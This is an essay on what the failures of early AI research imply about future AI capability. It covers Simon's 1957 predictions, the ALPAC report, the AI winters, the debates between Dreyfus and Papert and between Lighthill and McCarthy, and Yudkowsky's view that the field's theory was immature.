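# What past failures of AI research tell us about future AI capability

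## What early AI research promised, what it delivered, and what a failure can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a text or proving a theorem. The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy, the professor who proposed the workshop, hypothesized that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Soon afterwards, leading members of the field predicted that machines would match the best human chess players and mathematicians within about ten years. Those predictions were off by decades. In the 1970s, and again in the late 1980s, the field lost much of its funding and standing after disappointing results. People have argued ever since about what these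 failures imply for future AI.

Researchers split early over how to build such a machine. In symbolic AI, programmers write explicit symbols and rules for the machine to manipulate. A symbolic program for geometry, for example, holds statements about lines and angles and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns the strengths of the connections from examples. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the pioneering network was the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built at Cornell with US Navy funding. Its 400 light sensors fed about 1,000 artificial neurons, which produced a single output. Symbolic AI produced most of the period's famous promises and most of its disappointments.

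### The predictions of 1957

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell of the Carnegie Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation, and Simon and Newell (1958) published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations, had so far dealt with problems that people could state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of what executives decide is not like that. People handle such decisions with heuristics, rules of thumb that often help and guarantee nothing, and Simon and Newell held that computers could now use heuristics too. Simon then made four predictions for the following ten years:

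1. A digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out of the competition.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem in mathematics.
3. A computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

Simon added, without giving a date, that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future." Such machines would be close to what researchers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost.

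Simon acknowledged to his audience that the evidence was thin, warning that successful heuristic programs were "still very few" (reprinted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). He cited a program that learned to tell two printed characters apart, a computer that designed small electric motors, another that played fair checkers, and one at the University of Illinois that composed music. His main example was the Logic Theorist, which he had written with Newell and the programmer J. C. Shaw. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), an early and hostile survey of the field by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, reports that the Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics.

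The mathematician Richard Bellman, also at RAND, criticized the predictions at once. In a March 1958 letter to the journal, he offered would-be prophets a mocking "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism*, 2019). Simon and Newell replied with their own *Letter to the Editor*, in which they took him to be calling the predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

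Only the chess prediction could be tested beyond dispute. No computer was champion in November 1967, and thirty more years passed before IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match. The predictions about a theorem and music depended on judgments of what is "important" or has "considerable" value. Whether the psychology prediction came true depended partly on what counts as a psychological theory. Simon thought a program that simulates human thought was one, a claim that Gigerenzer and Goldstein say would be bold from almost anyone else. Simon never recanted. In an email exchange with Rapaport (1998), he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again in the same position.

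Other researchers were as hopeful. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources, found that the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be ready to take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser also found that later writers exaggerate the early hype. For example, a 1970 magazine article attributed to Minsky the much-repeated forecast of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he vehemently denied having made it. Many computer scientists were also less optimistic than Good and Minsky. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists were asked when machines would reach adult human intelligence, and 27 percent chose twenty years or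 less while 42 percent chose more than fifty.

### Chess and the combinatorial explosion

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had explained the central difficulty of computer chess before anyone had a working program. The obvious method is to try every legal move, then every reply, and so on to a fixed depth, and choose the move that leads to the best position the opponent cannot prevent. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) took 30 as the typical number of legal moves. At that rate, a program must examine 30 positions to look one move ahead, 30 × 30 = 900 to look two moves ahead, and 30⁶, or 729 million, to look six moves ahead (three by each player).

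Shannon rounded this up to a billion. A machine that judged one position every microsecond, a speed he thought very optimistic, would need more than 16 minutes for each move, and it would still play weakly. Looking one move further for each player multiplies the work by 900 again, so the machine would take about a week to choose one move. For a whole game of 40 moves a side, Shannon estimated 10<sup>120</sup> variations.

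The number of possibilities multiplies with every further step considered. This is called the combinatorial explosion, and it limits the benefit of better hardware, because a computer 900 times as fast can search only one move further for each player. Shannon proposed searching selectively instead. He cited an experiment in which a chess master considered just 44 positions before choosing a move. But a program needs a rule for which moves to ignore, and a crude rule throws out strong moves that look bad at first, such as a queen sacrifice.

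Chess programmers did not find a good rule in the next decade. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos produced a program that played on a reduced, six-by-six board and could beat a beginner. Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704, from about 1957, played on the full board and could defeat an inexperienced opponent, according to History of Information. Newell, Shaw and Simon described their own program in 1958 and wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give machines the power to fulfil the predictions about theorems and music. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat that program in 35 moves. Dreyfus, the source for this game, wanted to embarrass the field, but he also quotes the three programmers' own verdict that all the programs played "mediocre" chess. By 1967, the year of Simon's deadline, MIT's MacHack VI had, according to ChessBase, defeated a player rated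 1500, which is the level of an ordinary club player.

### General problem solving

Newell, Shaw and Simon designed their next program, the General Problem Solver, to work on any problem that a programmer could state as a starting point, a goal and a set of permitted steps. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference, looked for a step that would reduce it, and repeated the process. By 1959 it could solve the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which a party must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. According to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*, the program set the pattern for almost a decade of AI research.

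The program did not grow into a general theory of thought. In December 1962 Newell listed the organisational problems that had arisen in it and its relatives, and admitted that most remained "unsolved to some extent". The National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (1997) describes how he devoted more and more of his effort to the "limitations and inflexibilities" of these early models. Theorem proving followed a similar course. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program of 1959 proved textbook theorems, and a year later Gelernter wrote that almost no expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. That year had already passed without such a result when Dreyfus wrote.

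### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation was the most expensive and best documented of the early failures. On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that turned selected Russian sentences into readable English, such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil." The Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation together spent about $19.8 million on a decade of further work. The agencies then wanted to know what the work had achieved, and the National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported its conclusions in *Language and Machines* (1966).

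The committee concluded that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text" and that none was "in immediate prospect". By machine translation it meant producing useful English from the source text without human translation or editing. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project tried to produce useful output but needed human editors to repair it. The repaired text took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary translation. In a 1965 test, people who read physics papers in raw machine output were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The committee also printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology, one of which rendered "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets". It said the 1954 sentences were more readable than any of these samples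 because the earlier team had worked with simple or selected text.

The committee based its case not only on feasibility but also on its finding that there was no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators on its books looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The members wrote that their attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need. They still wanted research to continue, and supported spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on the computer study of language.

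In a news article on the aftermath of the ALPAC report, Nelson (1967) found a small number of American institutions still working on machine translation, among them Georgetown, the University of Texas and the CIA. Pangeanic, a translation company, adds Wayne State University to the list on its page *ALPAC report* and judges that writers have exaggerated the report's effect. The claim in a standard AI textbook, quoted by Muehlhauser, that the report ended all US government funding for translation projects is therefore too strong.

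### The winters

An AI winter is a period when AI research loses funding and standing because its results disappoint. Most histories date the first to about 1973, when the British scientist James Lighthill published a critical review, after which his government ended support for AI at all but two universities. At about the same time, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, reduced its spending on the field. Neural networks had lost their funding a little earlier, after Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved in a 1969 book that simple networks of the time could not do certain things. *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* (Ballatore and Natale, 2023) reports that for a decade many researchers avoided calling their own projects "AI".

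Historians disagree about how severe this AI winter was. Nils Nilsson, himself an AI researcher, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept total funding up. Ballatore and Natale reject the pattern of winters and summers. They argue that doubt and enthusiasm were both present throughout, and that "failure" is more a cultural judgement than an objective event. This is a fair warning about how people tell the history, but it matters less for a claim such as Simon's first prediction, which had a date and a result.

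The boom that Nilsson describes rested on expert systems, symbolic programs that hold a specialist's knowledge of a narrow field as a large set of rules. One of them, R1, configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Japan announced a ten-year plan for intelligent computers in 1981. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to textbook figures that Muehlhauser cites. Then the market crashed. IEEE Spectrum explains that expert systems needed specialised hardware and could not compete with cheap desktop computers. Muehlhauser thinks the period mostly promised useful narrow products, with little talk of human-level machines. If so, the crash is weaker evidence about AGI than the misses of the 1960s. The phrase "AI winter" dates from 1984, near the height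 of this boom, when senior researchers on a conference panel warned their colleagues that inflated expectations could end in one.

### Five things a failure can show

Conversable Economist observes that too much optimism in 1957 does not prove that similar optimism today is unfounded. A missed goal has at least five possible explanations, and they lead to different expectations about what will happen next.

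| What the failure shows | Meaning | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic limit | A barrier that no machine of the kind in question could pass, whatever its program, size or training | Failure at the same point through every change of method and every increase in computing power |
| Limit of a method | A barrier that stops one approach but leaves the goal reachable by another | Diminishing returns until researchers change the approach, then new progress |
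| Limit of means | A barrier set by too little computing power, data or money | Improvement as these grow, even with much the same ideas |
| Immature theory | The field does not yet understand what it is trying to build, so its failures say little about the goal | Isolated successes that do not add up, and no sound basis for any date until the understanding comes |
| Forecaster's error | The work went normally and the prediction was wrong | Further progress at about the old pace, with success later than promised |

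Machine translation as it stood in 1966 can illustrate all five.

The librarian Mortimer Taube had already argued in 1961 that machine translation had an intrinsic limit. In Muehlhauser's summary, Taube reasoned that the words of one language do not correspond one to one with those of another, so translation takes intuition, which computers cannot have. Dreyfus drew a related conclusion about digital computers from the record as a whole. If Taube was right, money for fully automatic translation was wasted in 1966 and would be in any later year, however good the machines became.

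The printed samples contain small examples of two other barriers. The Russian word *luk* means both "onion" and "bow". Two of the four systems left it in the English text as "LUK", presumably because their dictionaries had no entry for it. This is a limit of means, which more money for dictionary-making would remove. The other two systems had the entry and printed "onion/bow", in a list of plants between peas and pine trees. A larger dictionary would not fix that error, because a method that replaces each word separately cannot use the surrounding words to choose between meanings. Shannon wrote in 1963 that first-rate translation would probably require a program with at least some primitive notion of meaning, which places the barrier in the method. A statement published with the ALPAC report gives some support to the view that the barrier was one of means. It warns that experiments with miniature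 models of language had "proved seriously deceptive", and that researchers could tackle the real problems only with a grammar, dictionary and text collection above a certain size.

Victor Yngve, who led translation research at MIT, told the committee he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. But he wrote that it would take "considerable basic knowledge" that "we simply don't have at the moment", and that how soon anyone would obtain it was "anybody's guess". On this view, the theory was immature, and the $19.8 million had paid for attempts to build something that nobody yet understood. The failure of those attempts didn't show that automatic translation was impossible, or how soon it would arrive.

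The fifth explanation is that the fault lay in the promise. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early translation researcher who became a critic of the field, recalled a growing feeling that a working system was close. Researchers had solved many problems quickly and did not see that these were the simplest ones. Meanwhile, the work was producing useful tools. A West German military translation agency had a computer print a glossary of the technical terms in each document, in the order in which they occurred. In the agency's trials, translators with ordinary dictionaries took on average 66 percent longer than translators with the glossary, who also made a third fewer errors. Someone who looked at such results and ignored what enthusiasts had said in 1954 could have seen a young technology improving at an ordinary rate, and would have expected more such aids in the following years and full translation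 later.

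## The view that the failures revealed an intrinsic limit

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, made the fullest early argument that AI had met an intrinsic limit. He gave an informal talk at the RAND Corporation in August 1964 and expanded it into *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* the next year. Dreyfus asked how far programmers could get a digital computer, which works on separate symbols in definite steps, to do the simple things that children and some animals do, such as playing games and recognising patterns. He set aside whether a robot could think or fall in love.

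Minsky's colleague Papert (1968) replied to Dreyfus in a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He separated three claims that he thought Dreyfus had confused: that a limit exists somewhere, that research had stagnated, and that the limit lay only a little beyond what machines could already do. Papert wrote that the first claim would be of no use to researchers unless someone could also tell them where the limit was.

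### One pattern in four fields

Dreyfus began with AI's record, which he saw as early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs still played poorly. Research on problem solving and translation had stalled after promising starts, and Harvard's translation group had dropped its work on Russian to study English syntax.

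The fourth field, pattern recognition, fits less well, because Dreyfus himself wrote that it had no simple early successes. Forecasts for the field did miss their dates, however. In 1957 one researcher expected that within about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. Two years later Bar-Hillel, the translation researcher turned critic, wrote that the best estimate he knew for a reliable print reader was five years. By 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard foresaw only machines that would read very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript.

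The researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress in AI as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus answered that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. He contrasted the climber with someone trying to reach higher and higher speeds. As a vehicle approaches the speed of light, each gain is harder to achieve than the last, but it is still a gain of the same kind. The climber also gains height with every branch, but the tree ends, and nothing he has learned about branches will take him further. Partway through, the two cases look much the same, since both show early gains and then a slowdown. To show that AI researchers were in the climber's position, Dreyfus needed to explain what their programs lacked.

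Papert denied that AI had stagnated. Dreyfus had not said how he measured progress, or how much of it would refute him. Nearly all his evidence came from early work, much of it reprinted in a 1963 anthology, and the latest chess result he cited was a novice's victory over a program in 1960. Papert compared AI with aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aircraft, while their successors solved specialised problems and often could not have built or flown an aircraft themselves. He argued that an outsider who judges every project by the intelligence of the finished machine will think a field is stagnating just when it is maturing.

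Papert's best example was chess. Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Papert arranged a game between Dreyfus and MacHack, the MIT program, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. Papert thought this left Dreyfus in a dilemma. If MacHack was a significant advance, then Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had already failed. If it was not, because it did not play like a world champion, then the boundary lay beyond the ability of most people and could hardly be called "near".

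Papert was clearly right about chess. He could not point to a comparable success in machine translation, where the ALPAC committee had reached much the same conclusion about the results as Dreyfus.

### Three abilities that programs lacked

Dreyfus explained the pattern by comparing how people and programs do the same tasks. He concluded that people have three ways of handling information that let them avoid the difficulties programs run into.

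Dreyfus took the idea of what he called fringe consciousness from chess. Newell and Simon had recorded a player thinking aloud, who noticed that an enemy rook was undefended before he began working through moves and replies. Dreyfus called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out". He argued that zeroing in could not be a fast, unconscious form of counting out, because a player who could count out thousands of positions unconsciously would have no reason to stop at the rook and continue slowly and consciously. Dreyfus thought that cues from the whole board, which the player never considers one by one, make one area look promising, much as a person who knows a house sees its front as more than a facade. Papert replied that how thinking feels is weak evidence of how the brain works, and even weaker evidence of how a machine must work. He also loosely compared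 zeroing in to the routine that chess programs used to pick out plausible moves before the search began.

The second ability is telling the essential from the accidental. Dreyfus used Newell and Simon's own comparison between the General Problem Solver and a person solving the same logic problem. In one of the five discrepancies they noted, the person saw that applying a certain rule would only undo an earlier use of it, so he went back and corrected the earlier step. Nothing in the program corresponded to this. Newell and Simon suggested adding a little hindsight to the program, a repair that Dreyfus likened to the epicycles of ancient astronomy.

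Dreyfus made a stronger point about Newell, Shaw and Simon's planning program, which first solved a simplified version of a problem and then used the solution as a guide. To simplify problems, the program relied on a distinction between eight essential logical rules and four inessential ones. Newell, Shaw and Simon had drawn that distinction themselves before they programmed anything, so the insight did not come from the machine. Papert agreed that an intelligent robot would need to tell the essential from the accidental. But people can do this only where they have the relevant knowledge, and the programs had almost none. Papert asked whether a program plays badly "because it is a computer or because it is an ignorant computer".

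Dreyfus called the third ability ambiguity tolerance and took his main example from Bar-Hillel. In it, Little John finally finds his toy box, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A reader knows at once that this is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, and that supplying a computer with a universal encyclopedia was "utterly chimerical". Dreyfus added that people settle a meaning only as far as they need to. "Stand near me" can mean pressing close when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. He thought that recognising a face or a painter's style takes all three abilities together.

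Dreyfus argued that even if someone could store all the facts, neither a person nor a machine could search such an enormous list to resolve an ambiguity. Papert thought this showed how little Dreyfus knew about programming. Nobody reads a telephone directory from the first page to find a number, because the names are in alphabetical order, and programmers had much better techniques than alphabetical ordering. Dreyfus had considered the most obvious procedure, seen that it would fail, and concluded that every procedure would. Papert used the term "unthinkable fallacy" for declaring a procedure impossible because one cannot think how to carry it out.

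### The turn from the record to philosophy

Up to this point Dreyfus had argued from what programs and people did. He wrote that only experiment could determine how far faster machines and cleverer heuristics would get, though the slowdown suggested that "the boundary may be near". Nobody had shown that progress must continue or that it must stop. He then set out to prove from the nature of the information itself that a boundary exists, "near or far off". A digital computer can accept only discrete, unambiguous data. Dreyfus argued that everyday situations do not come in that form, and that a programmer who tries to force them into it runs into one of three contradictions.

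One argument is that the list of factors that could matter is endless. A program that bets on horses can take account of each horse's age, jockey and past performance, but the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checks every possible factor never finishes, and one that leaves some out will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert pointed out that people leave factors out too, and that any gambler will sometimes do worse than another gambler. The argument shows that a machine cannot be infallible, but this does not prevent it from being as good as a human.

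Another problem is an infinite regress. Before anyone can solve a vaguely stated problem, they must decide which facts and steps matter. If a second program makes that decision for the first, it faces a vaguely stated problem of its own and needs a third program. According to Dreyfus, people avoid this regress because a sense of dissatisfaction guides them, and they often learn what they needed only when something relieves that dissatisfaction.

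The last argument is that interpreting language is circular. A word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings are just as open, so a computer would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle any. Papert answered with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither equation alone determines x or y, but together they give x = 100 and y = 1. Programs routinely solved problems of this form.

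Papert's replies show that the first and third arguments do not prove impossibility. But they do not provide a program that can translate, and he acknowledged that resolving ambiguity was "a serious problem" in practice.

Dreyfus also faced an objection to the idea of any intrinsic limit. The brain is a physical object, and a digital computer can in principle simulate any physical process, so it can in principle produce whatever behaviour a brain produces. He accepted this but replied that nobody knew the equations that govern the brain, and that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take a prohibitive amount of time. This is a large concession, because missing equations and slow computers are barriers that research and engineering might remove. It left him with an intrinsic limit only on programs that work with explicit facts and rules, and a practical obstacle to everything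 else.

### Where Dreyfus drew the boundary

Dreyfus next sorted intelligent activity into four areas, according to whether they call on the three human abilities.

| Area | What marks it | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and context do not matter | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Open to programs |
| Non-formal | Meaning and context matter and nobody has made them explicit | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | Closed to digital computers |
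| Simple formal | Explicit rules and few enough possibilities to calculate | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Open to programs, and the site of AI's only unqualified successes |
| Complex formal | Explicit rules but too many possibilities to calculate | Chess, Go, proofs in parts of mathematics that have no general decision procedure | Open only to a small extent |

He thought researchers had succeeded in the associationistic and simple formal areas and wrongly assumed that the other two were more of the same.

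Papert focused on the line Dreyfus drew between checkers and chess. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. But even with only five legal moves in each position, fewer than the seven or so that Papert thought typical, there are 5<sup>20</sup> sequences of twenty moves, or about 95 trillion. A machine that examined one every microsecond would need three years to choose a single move. Samuel's checkers program therefore did not play well by examining every possibility, and a chess program could not do so either. Chess offers more moves in each position and is much harder, but this is a difference of quantity. Dreyfus had conceded that the line might not be absolute, but insisted that in practice the difference in degree became a difference in kind.

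In his conclusion, Dreyfus wrote that current difficulties suggest "that the boundary is near", though twenty pages earlier he had written only that it "may be near". The philosophical argument between the two passages cannot explain the change, since he had said that this argument held whether the boundary was near or far. His claim that the boundary was near therefore rests entirely on AI's record up to 1965, the part of his case that Papert weakened most.

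Dreyfus asserted an intrinsic limit on digital computers, which for machines in general was only the limit of one method. Progress in the two closed areas, he wrote, "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example. In the meantime he recommended partnerships, such as a chess player who picks out a promising area and has a computer count out the moves. In a 1967 paper that Papert quotes, he repeated that his argument concerned digital computers only, since the brain obviously produces intelligent behaviour. His comparisons with alchemy and with climbing a tree to reach the moon fit this restriction, because people did eventually make gold from lead and reach the moon, but by other means.

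Papert distinguished four barriers: a task may be impossible for any finite machine, require a better theory, cost more than anyone will pay, or need more talented people than the field has. He thought the last two were the main barriers to building a mildly intelligent robot. He also objected that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about every possible digital computer from the small machines of the first decade.

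In another 1967 paper, Dreyfus argued that a computer would need a body to be intelligent. He cited an MIT robot that took minutes to pick up a block, and doubted that such a machine could ever play ping-pong. According to Papert, the experimenters had deliberately chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easy to reprogram. He added that the time fell by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's paper was in press, and that the same robot had caught a ball. The episode supports Papert's complaint that Dreyfus lacked an ability he thought uniquely human, that of telling a basic difficulty from an accident of one experiment.

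### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

James Lighthill, the next influential critic, reached a similar verdict with almost no philosophical argument. He was professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge and an outsider to AI. Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants and asked him for an independent view. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and the Council published his survey, with replies from specialists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

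Lighthill divided the field into three categories. He saw respectable if disappointing progress in two of them, practical automation and computer models of the brain. He called the third "building robots" and included in it programs that solved puzzles or used language in miniature worlds. Its supporters claimed that it united the other two into one science, but Lighthill thought it had failed.

Lighthill singled out one general cause of disappointment, "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". Shannon had described the explosion for chess moves, while Lighthill was concerned with its effect on programs that store knowledge. As a program's store of facts grows, the number of ways to combine them grows much faster. Ten facts form 120 different groups of three, while a hundred facts form 161,700. Researchers had hoped to prove theorems by computer using general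 procedures from mathematical logic, but Lighthill reported that the explosion had rapidly cancelled the benefit of faster machines.

Lighthill found that the programs that worked relied on large amounts of human knowledge about a narrow subject. One program, DENDRAL, inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, and did well because its makers had studied in great detail how the two were related. The best chess programs had reached the standard of English county club players by judging positions with a formula that people had constructed. Lighthill wrote that "the intelligence contribution is human" and that the computer supplied speed and reliability.

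The hardest case for Lighthill was a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that conversed in English about toy blocks on a table. He admired it greatly and added a postscript to explain why it had not changed his mind. A large computer running very sophisticated software could barely keep up a slow conversation about a few blocks. He expected the same methods to fail in any much wider world because of the combinatorial explosion.

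Lighthill was mostly describing the limit of one method, general-purpose search with little knowledge to guide it. He also reported a general conclusion among those who had studied the work that nobody should expect, in the 20th century, highly general systems that could learn and handle a large store of knowledge. That forecast was right, as no such system existed by 2000. He declined to speculate about anything later. He came closest to claiming an intrinsic limit when he remarked that the brain's powers of self-organisation "may actually be unattainable through ingenious software developments".

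John McCarthy, who had proposed the Dartmouth workshop, wrote a rebuttal, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He denied that the combinatorial explosion had taken anyone by surprise, saying that AI researchers had recognised it from the beginning and that a heuristic, in the usual sense of the word, was a device for reducing it. He conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general heuristics for proving theorems. He also thought that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main scientific activity, studying how problem solving works, regardless of the application or whether the solver is an animal or a machine. In the published report, Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, used similar grounds to defend the category Lighthill had condemned.

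McCarthy's view of problem solving also conflicts with Dreyfus's. McCarthy held that the process depends more on the problem than on the solver, so chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". If he was right, people face the combinatorial explosion too and have some way of handling it, which programmers might discover. Dreyfus believed that people never face it, because they do not search until they have zeroed in. The explosion is an intrinsic limit for computers only if Dreyfus was right about this and no program can find a shortcut of its own.

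McCarthy had his own criticisms of AI research. He wrote that several times someone had invented a general scheme that was supposed to handle any problem once a programmer supplied the knowledge, and that in two cases faith in such a scheme had led to published predictions that failed. He also thought researchers published too many papers reporting that a computer had done something new without explaining how. He had bet £250 that chess programs would improve on Lighthill's "experienced amateur" level by 1978, and said he would be disappointed but not extremely surprised to lose. But he could see no way to set a date after which a lack of master-level chess should count against the field as a whole. This is a reasonable attitude to a hard problem, but it means that no run of failures in chess, however long, would have counted as evidence of a limit.

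### Whether neural networks vindicate Dreyfus

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compared Dreyfus's 1965 paper with what happened over the following half-century. They called several of its predictions "astoundingly prescient". Dreyfus had foreseen that the optimism of the time would fade, that good chess programs were a long way off and that ambiguity would be a serious obstacle. They thought he was often right for the right reasons, but overconfident about the limits of computers. By 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages at least understandably, and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of ambiguity. Dreyfus had not expected researchers to develop new methods for the problems he described. He later said he had never claimed such achievements were impossible, but Armstrong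 and colleagues gave no weight to this, because the 1965 text strongly suggests a limit.

Armstrong and colleagues' praise for Dreyfus can be reconciled with Papert's scorn, because Papert mostly examined Dreyfus's arguments, several of which were bad, while they mostly examined his predictions, several of which came true. They added that readers in 1965 had good reason to trust the experts over a philosopher with no background in the field. But they thought the experts were wrong to give no credence to his analysis and to ignore the cycle of success and stalling that he had pointed out.

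Dreyfus's case has since become both stronger and weaker. The language models of 2026 are neural networks and do not work in the way he attacked. Their behaviour may conform to rules, but according to *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), they have no explicit rules to consult as they run.

Parts of the 1965 paper now read like a description of this approach. Dreyfus wrote that the only way to make a computer understand and translate a language "is to program it to learn about the world". He observed that people learn non-formal skills from examples. He quoted Shannon's hope for a computer that would work with patterns and "vague similarities", and whose individual components would have no easily described function. He also quoted two researchers who complained that every program depended on its programmer to tell it which features of an image to look for. They could "barely guess"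 how to overcome this restriction.

But Dreyfus considered and rejected learning as a solution, because he thought learning a language already required the three human abilities. He also took Shannon to be describing a non-digital machine. Today's networks run on digital computers, and they translate and recognise varied patterns, two of the tasks he had placed in the closed, non-formal area. He was largely right about hand-written rules but wrong about digital computers, which were the subject of his main conclusion.

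A defender could say that a neural network is a different kind of device, which the digital computer only simulates. Dreyfus granted that such simulation was possible in principle, but he also told researchers they could do "nothing directly" toward building intelligent machines until a new kind of computer came along. Researchers who followed that advice would not have built the present systems. The defence also abandons the claimed limit on digital computers, because if they can get past it by simulating another device, it does not limit what they can do.

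Philosophers who continue Dreyfus's line of thought have mostly changed their objection. According to *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), Dreyfus argued in writings from 1965 to 2012 that both symbolic AI and neural networks neglect the way people are involved in a world that matters to them. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) criticizes current systems in the same tradition, but concedes that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, "appear to have solved the mechanical problem Dreyfus identified". A transformer computes how strongly each word in a passage bears on the others, so it can use context to choose between meanings. The objection is now that it calculates relevance without caring about anything. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues separately that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model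 the systems that AGI would have to reproduce.

The objection about caring may be correct, but the failures of the 1960s no longer support it. In 1965 the evidence that programs lacked something essential was that they could not translate or recognise varied patterns. Now that machines do these things, either they have what Dreyfus thought was missing or the tasks never required it. The 2025 paper on hallucination still ties the claimed limit to performance by attributing language models' false statements to their lack of any grounding in the world. If that is right, such errors should persist in systems of this design however large they become, a prediction that researchers can test on later models.

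## The view that the failures revealed an immature theory

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky treated AI's record as evidence of how little researchers knew, whereas Dreyfus and Lighthill had treated it as evidence about what computers can do. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small California nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and wrote the chapter for a book on global catastrophes. He agreed that AI is hard, but he thought the field's embarrassment came from how easily people believe they understand AI when they do not. He remarked that astronomers have no reputation for promising to build stars and then failing, though that is hard too.

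If he was right, the missed deadlines say little about how far away the goal was.

### Why people overestimate their understanding

In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) compared AI research with ordinary engineering. Engineers build chips that multiply reliably by choosing designs they understand, even though no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program multiplies correctly. Similarly, a civil engineer can design a bridge that she can show will carry at least 30 tons without knowing which of all possible structures would. Yudkowsky thought that early AI researchers expected their programs to be intelligent without any comparable account of why they would be.

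Yudkowsky suspected that the word "intelligence" helped to hide this gap. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are much alike. He argued that they unknowingly do the same with anything they think of as intelligent, so they form expectations about a program even when they know nothing about its design. He cited an experiment by Barrett and Keil in which people heard stories about a fictional computer with sensors covering the whole earth and still thought of it in strongly human terms. The experiment supports the general tendency, but it did not test researchers judging programs they had written.

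Yudkowsky linked this habit to what E. T. Jaynes, a theorist of probability, called the mind projection fallacy, which is mistaking a state of your own knowledge for a property of the thing you are thinking about. Calling a phenomenon mysterious, for example, suggests that mystery is one of its properties, like its weight, when it is a fact about the person who doesn't understand it. Yudkowsky gave the example of old magazine covers on which a giant insect from space carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and painted the scene as if the insect would too.

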